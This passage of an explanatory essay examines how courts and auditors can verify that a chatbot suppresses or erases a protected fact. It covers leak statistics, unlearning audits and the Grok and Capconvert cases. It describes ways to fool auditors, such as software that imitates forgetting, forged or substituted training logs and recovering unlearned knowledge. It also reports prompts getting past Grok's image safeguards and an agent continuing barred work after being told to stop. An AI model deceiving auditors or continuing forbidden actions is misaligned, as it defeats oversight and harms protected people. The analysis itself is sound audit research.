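Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a classic 1983 article for the point that zero observed events do not mean zero risk. Medical researchers have since recommended that surgeons report an upper bound on the risk of a complication even when none of their patients has had it. The table applies the same reasoning to leaks.

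| Answers tested | Leaks possible in 100,000 similar questions if the test found none | If the test found one |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 160 |
| 30,000 | 10 | 16 |
| 300,000 | 1 | 1.6 |

The last column uses the Clopper–Pearson method, an exact version of the calculation that also works when a test finds leaks. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models and describes two weaknesses. The bound holds only with the chosen confidence, here 95 per cent. If leaks are rare, a tester also needs a very large number of answers to show that the rate is above zero.

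The tester also has to decide beforehand what counts as a leak. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a model's failure rate by the number of questions it will receive to estimate how many times it will fail. In tests with 90 prompts, the model Gemma failed to refuse in 14.14 per cent of its answers. All of these answers were failures under a middle definition, but only the harmful ones were under the strictest. For Berg, the tester would have to decide whether "she had some legal trouble years ago" is a leak, and changing that decision after the test could turn a pass into a failure.

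### Why the result does not carry over to other questions

The rule of three assumes that the test questions are a random sample of the questions people will ask. Suppose one question in 500 makes the chatbot leak half the time, and the rest never cause a leak. The overall leak rate is then one in 1,000. A lawyer who asks 3,000 different questions once each has a 95 per cent chance of seeing a leak. If she gets her 3,000 answers by asking 30 questions 100 times each, she has a 94 per cent chance of missing the problem, because her 30 questions probably include none that cause leaks.

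Leaks may well be concentrated in a few questions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that much of the risk often comes from the few questions most likely to produce a bad answer. They measured this likelihood for each question in a small test and used the ten highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set. If *p* is the leak probability of the worst question among *n*, their method assumes that −log(−log *p*) rises linearly with log *n*.

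For example, suppose the worst of 100 questions about Berg produces a leak once in 1,000 answers, and the worst of 1,000 questions produces one once in 100. The line predicts that the worst of 10,000 will produce a leak about once in 22 answers, and the worst of 100,000 about once in eight. When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions about dangerous substances to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy would help a provider decide whether to strengthen a filter, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a court.

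The method also assumes that the test questions resemble the real ones, so a test in English gives no bound for questions in Finnish, and a test of October's model gives no bound for November's. The tester also cannot assume that the provider treats test questions like any others, because a provider that recognised the lawyer's account could apply a stricter filter to it.

The result of a check also depends on how the model picks its words. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had supposedly unlearned a set of news articles. One question was which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. Three unlearned models answered with irrelevant text when they always chose the most probable word, but each gave the correct number, 669, at least once in 64 sampled answers.

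But a model retrained without the articles also produced 669 in one of its 64 answers. It may have guessed, since 669 is close to 666, or learned the number elsewhere. A tester who asks about Berg often enough will eventually get a correct guess too. The tester should therefore ask the same questions about invented pharmacists and see how often the chatbot's answers include a conviction.

### Searching the provider's logs

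If the provider has stored its users' conversations, it has a better sample than any outside tester, because it has the questions people actually asked. It can search those conversations for answers that mention both Berg and her conviction, including leaks in unexpected places, such as a conversation about where to buy cough medicine.

If the provider searches for leaks with the same software that filters its answers, the search will miss whatever the filter missed. An independent classifier or a human reader should therefore check a random sample of the answers. Finding no leaks in 3,000 answers could still mean up to about 100 leaks per 100,000 answers if the check catches every leak, or about 200 if it misses half.

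Logs are also incomplete, because users delete conversations and some business customers pay for a service that stores none. Reading other people's chats to protect one woman's privacy intrudes on theirs, so a court should limit the search to conversations about her.

### Looking inside the model

For an erasure order, an auditor needs evidence about the weights. One approach, membership inference, tests whether a particular text was in the training data. The auditor measures how well the model predicts the 2009 report and compares the result with those for similar reports that were not in the training data. *What Should LLMs Forget?* cites studies in which such tests did barely better than chance on language models, especially with short texts. Even a reliable test would not show whether the weights encode the conviction, because the model could have learned of it from another article.

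An auditor with a copy of the weights can also train the model a little more and see whether the conviction comes back. Feng and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which unlearning hazardous biology lowered a model's score on a test of the subject from 64.4 to 29.9 per cent. Training the model on five examples from the material it was meant to keep raised the score to 62.4 per cent. Testing the unlearned model's ordinary answers would not have revealed that the knowledge could be recovered.

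A dishonest provider can also use a model's answers to deceive an auditor. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built software that recognises the items a model has been asked to forget and responds as the model would to something it had never seen. This version left the model unchanged, and another changed only its last layer. Together they passed checks based on outputs about 97 per cent of the time. An honest provider's output filter does something similar when it hides Berg's conviction, so an answer that omits the conviction can't prove that it has been erased from the model.

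One method is to run the old and new models side by side and compare their activations. If the provider has really removed something, the activations should change more for the forgotten items than for similar items the model was supposed to keep. The method measures this change in four ways and requires at least two to show a clear difference. It classified 95 to 99 per cent of cases correctly and rejected more than 99 per cent of attempted deceptions. These experiments used image classifiers, so the figures may not apply to language models. The method also assumes that the software used to run the models reports their activations accurately.

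*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) tests the unlearning method instead of one finished model. Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee that any test result is at most e^ε times as likely with either the unlearned model or one retrained without the data as it is with the other. If ε is 0, no test can distinguish the two models, and if ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7.

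The auditor secretly chooses which batches of data to include in training and then remove. Someone who sees only the model after unlearning tries to guess which batches those were. If the guesses are right too often, ε must be large. Methods with a guarantee passed the audit. For common methods without one, including gradient ascent, the audit often showed that ε was above 50, and a factor of e^50 offers no protection. The audit can refute a provider's claim but can't confirm it, and it requires many rounds of training, which would be far too expensive with a large commercial model.

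### Why the weights cannot prove what was left out

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an auditor cannot verify compliance from a model's final weights, because different training data can produce the same weights.

Models learn from small batches of documents. For each document, the software calculates a gradient, which shows how fast the model's error on that document would rise if each weight increased. To reduce the error, the software subtracts a small multiple of the average gradient from the weights:

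new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient of the batch)

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose the model has only one weight, and a batch contains the report about Berg, with a gradient of 0.2, and a recipe, with a gradient of 0.4. The average gradient is 0.3. A batch containing a weather report, with a gradient of 0.1, and a football result, with a gradient of 0.5, has the same average, so either batch produces the same new weight. Real models have billions of weights, which makes an exact match much harder to find, but Thudi and colleagues found close matches for standard image models.

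A training log can't prove that a provider left a document out of training. A provider that trained on a report covered by a court order could write a false log that lists other documents in its place, and a verifier who repeated the logged steps would arrive at nearly the same weights. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a provider can only prove that it followed a particular procedure, and that an outsider must be able to inspect that procedure.

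*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) replies that existing forgeries are easy to detect. Repeating a training step on different hardware produces tiny differences, but the errors in the forged steps were much larger, often by several orders of magnitude. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) adds a mathematical argument that, under certain assumptions, data with nearly the right gradient is so rare that a provider would almost never find it by chance. A verifier can therefore, in principle, detect false claims.

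These replies are convincing about false logs, but a provider can also cheat while keeping an accurate log. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a provider that retrains its model without the forbidden data. Wherever the original training used a forbidden item, the provider substitutes the most similar item it is allowed to keep. All the logged steps are genuine, so a verifier who repeats them finds no error, yet the model keeps much of what it learned from the removed data.

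This could happen to Berg even if the provider is honest. If the provider deletes the newspaper's report but retrains on a copy from another website, its log will correctly list the original as deleted.

### Proving that a procedure was run

A provider may not want to show an auditor its training data and weights, which are valuable secrets. It can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove to the auditor that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the inputs. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes a system with three such proofs. One shows that the provider trained the model as it claims, another shows that it carried out the unlearning, and the third shows that a specific item is no longer in the dataset.

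The provider first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the dataset and model so that the provider can't secretly swap them later. When someone requests a removal, the provider retrains the model without the item and produces a new proof. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses this approach and adds protection against forged training steps.

Such a proof would answer the objection that a dishonest provider controls everything an auditor sees. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, assumes that such a provider can alter the training data and logs or adjust the finished model to pass a test. A valid proof rules out much of this, but producing one takes far more computation than the training it covers, so it is hard to imagine one for a model the size of ChatGPT's. The auditor also has to confirm that the public chatbot uses the model in the proof. Even then, the proof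 covers only a particular file, and other files may contain the fact that Berg's order concerns.

### Grok's safeguards before a Dutch judge

Courts have had to decide, without any of these techniques, whether AI safeguards work. In late December 2025, X began letting users edit pictures with Grok. An advocacy group estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) decided a claim that Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online abuse, brought against xAI and two companies that run X.

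The companies said they had strengthened their safeguards on 4 and 20 January. On 6 March 2026 their lawyers categorically denied that Grok still allowed users to undress real people or create images of child abuse. On 9 March they repeated this and asked Offlimits which account, tool and exact prompts it had used in its tests, when it had run them and what the results were. That same day Offlimits got Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing, and Grok did not check whether he had agreed.

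On 26 March the judge ruled for Offlimits. The companies had claimed that it was impossible to create images of child abuse with Grok, but had also argued that nobody could guarantee 100 per cent compliance. They had described safeguards for Grok's website and for Grok inside X, but apparently not for the separate app. When they repeated Offlimits's prompts in Grok inside X, it refused them, but the judge did not think this removed the doubt. He was right, because image generators too can respond differently to the same prompt. If a prompt gets past the safeguards one time in ten, a single retest has a 90 per cent chance of ending in a refusal.

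The companies also admitted they had not tested prompts that mentioned a child's age, because such prompts are prohibited. The judge found this inconsistent with their certainty that the prompts could not work. A provider under an anonymity order might likewise say it can't test its chatbot without typing the protected name. A court can avoid that problem by expressly allowing the tests in its order.

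The judge banned the images and ordered xAI to confirm in writing that it had complied and to explain how. Each of the three companies faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day it disobeys, up to €10 million. The case concerned images, but a court could demand a similar written explanation from a provider that says it has suppressed a fact.

### An instruction is not proof

In July 2026 a federal magistrate judge in California considered whether telling an AI agent to stop was enough to comply with a court order. Capconvert, a marketing agency, had accused a former employee, Benjamin Brown, of using its confidential information to build a competing business. A temporary order barred him from using the information or any AI agent developed, trained or prompted with it. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) reports that Brown admitted his agents had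 kept using the information. He said he had told the agent to stop working and disable its scheduled jobs, and that only a background process had remained active.

The judge found that Brown had violated the order and said his distinction between his own actions and the agent's "rings hollow". Brown described himself as a layman but made technical arguments about how he had complied, and nothing showed that he had asked an expert whether his method would work. The ruling came on a request that Brown explain why the court should not hold him in contempt, so it was not yet a final contempt finding.

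A provider that adds a line to its chatbot's instructions and tests nothing would be in a similar position to Brown. The order also made his conduct easier to check because it banned the agents themselves, so Capconvert only had to show that he was still running them. A court could similarly order a provider to keep a particular web page out of retrieval. An expert can check compliance with that kind of order much more easily than compliance with a ban on a statement.

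### Who has to prove it

The Amsterdam judge accepted a few examples of the safeguards failing as enough to raise reasonable doubt, without requiring Offlimits to show how often they failed. The companies then had to show that their measures worked. This seems fair, because only the provider can inspect its logs and run millions of tests.

The burden of proof is usually heavier when a claimant asks a court to punish a breach. In England she must prove contempt beyond reasonable doubt, and in American civil cases she needs "clear and convincing" evidence. One saved conversation can be enough to prove that a chatbot disclosed a fact, but it must be complete, because a screenshot of the last answer could omit an earlier message in which the user supplied the fact and asked the chatbot to repeat it. If the court also requires proof of fault, the provider's main defence is its test records.

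Data protection law is more favourable to claimants. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it follows the law's basic principles, including accuracy. Berg could therefore ask a regulator to make the provider show what it did about the bribery claim. It would not be enough for the provider to reply that nobody had proved a leak.

### Who could carry out the audit

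Berg's lawyer can start testing immediately and knows what to look for, but she sees only the chatbot's answers. A court can appoint an expert to examine logs and weights under a duty of confidentiality, though the expert may still need the court's help to get access. In the Capconvert case, Brown resisted a forensic examination of one of his devices, and the judge ordered him to explain why his resistance was not also contempt.

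A data protection authority can demand information from a company, audit it and inspect its equipment, but it has little time for each case. A complaint by noyb about a wrong birth date has been pending since April 2024. The European Commission has powers over very large platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act (DSA), and in January 2026 it opened an investigation into the risks of Grok on X. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls that investigation a stress test for the law. She asks what anyone can expect of regulators in more contested cases if they can't enforce the rules against images of child abuse. A dispute over an accurate report of a pharmacist's old conviction would be one of those more contested cases.

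The DSA also lets approved researchers request internal data from these platforms and search engines. The research must concern "systemic" risks in the EU, so researchers could not request data to investigate Berg's case alone. They could study how often a large search engine's AI answers reveal information that the engine has delisted. The rules cover a separate chatbot only if the Commission has designated it as a very large service. A company can object to a request that would expose confidential information.

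### Tests that repeat the secret

An audit can spread the fact it is meant to help suppress. WikiMem's test sentences contain the suppressed fact, for example "Anna Berg was convicted of forgery". If a tester types such a sentence into a chatbot, the provider may store it and use it to train the next model.

The tester can instead ask open questions, such as "What is the pharmacist Anna Berg known for?", and compare the answers with the secret on her own computer. She should opt out of having her conversations used for training if the service allows it. She can also ask the same questions about 50 other pharmacists, so that an employee who reads the logs can't easily tell which one the court order is about.

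Giving an auditor access to the weights also risks exposing the deleted data. The method by Zhou and colleagues requires the model from both before and after the removal, and researchers have shown that comparing two such models can reveal what was deleted. The auditor should therefore work on the provider's premises and take away only the results.

A list of orders is itself sensitive. A provider could replace each name with a hash, a short code calculated from the name, but anyone who obtained the list could calculate the codes for every name in a phone book and look for matches. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret number, prevents this as long as the number stays secret. A public register could give half-yearly totals for orders and test results, without names or dates. For a superinjunction, even an entry without a name may reveal too much, so the court may have to keep the only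 record.

### A record for Anna Berg's two orders

A usable audit record would state in advance what the provider will test and what result counts as a pass. Xu and colleagues recommend that such reports also name the model version, describe the auditor's access and show whether the model could produce the fact before the change. The table shows what the record might contain for each of Berg's orders.

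| Entry | Order about the conviction | Order about the bribery claim |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a leak | Any answer that connects the pharmacist with the conviction, including answers to questions that don't name her | Any answer that makes the accusation or leaves no other conclusion |
| Lawful answers that must remain | The novelist's books and the pharmacy's opening hours | The same, plus general information about bribery in the drug trade |
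| Comparison | How often the chatbot gives invented pharmacists a conviction | How often it accuses invented pharmacists of taking bribes |
| Test with web search off | Whether the model knows the crime and the year | Whether the model makes up the accusation |
| Evidence about the weights | Only if a regulator orders erasure | Usually none, because there may be no training text to remove |
| When the order ends | Remove the filter rule and check that the chatbot can mention the conviction again | Keep checking if the claim is still false |

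For each order, the auditor could ask the chatbot 3,000 different questions in Finnish, Swedish and English, taking as many as possible from real conversations. A second person should read a sample of the answers to estimate how many leaks the marking software misses.

The record should also list every route by which the fact could reach a user. Suppose there are ten: the app, the programming interface, web search, the model without search, pasted documents, agents, saved chats, voice conversations, shared links and the summaries the chatbot keeps about users. If the auditor tests eight and seven pass, Xu and colleagues would report that the tests covered 80 per cent of the routes and that 70 per cent of all ten passed. Reporting both figures keeps readers from mistaking the two untested routes for passes. The figures are not probabilities of success, and splitting one route into two would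 change them.

The provider would repeat the tests after every change to the model, the filter or the search system, and whenever someone reported a leak. With 1,000 similar orders, each update would require testing 3 million answers. A provider could run the full test for orders where a leak would be most dangerous, such as those that protect witnesses, and test a random sample of the rest. Berg's lawyer would see only the part of the record about Berg, and the court would keep the key that connects it to her name.
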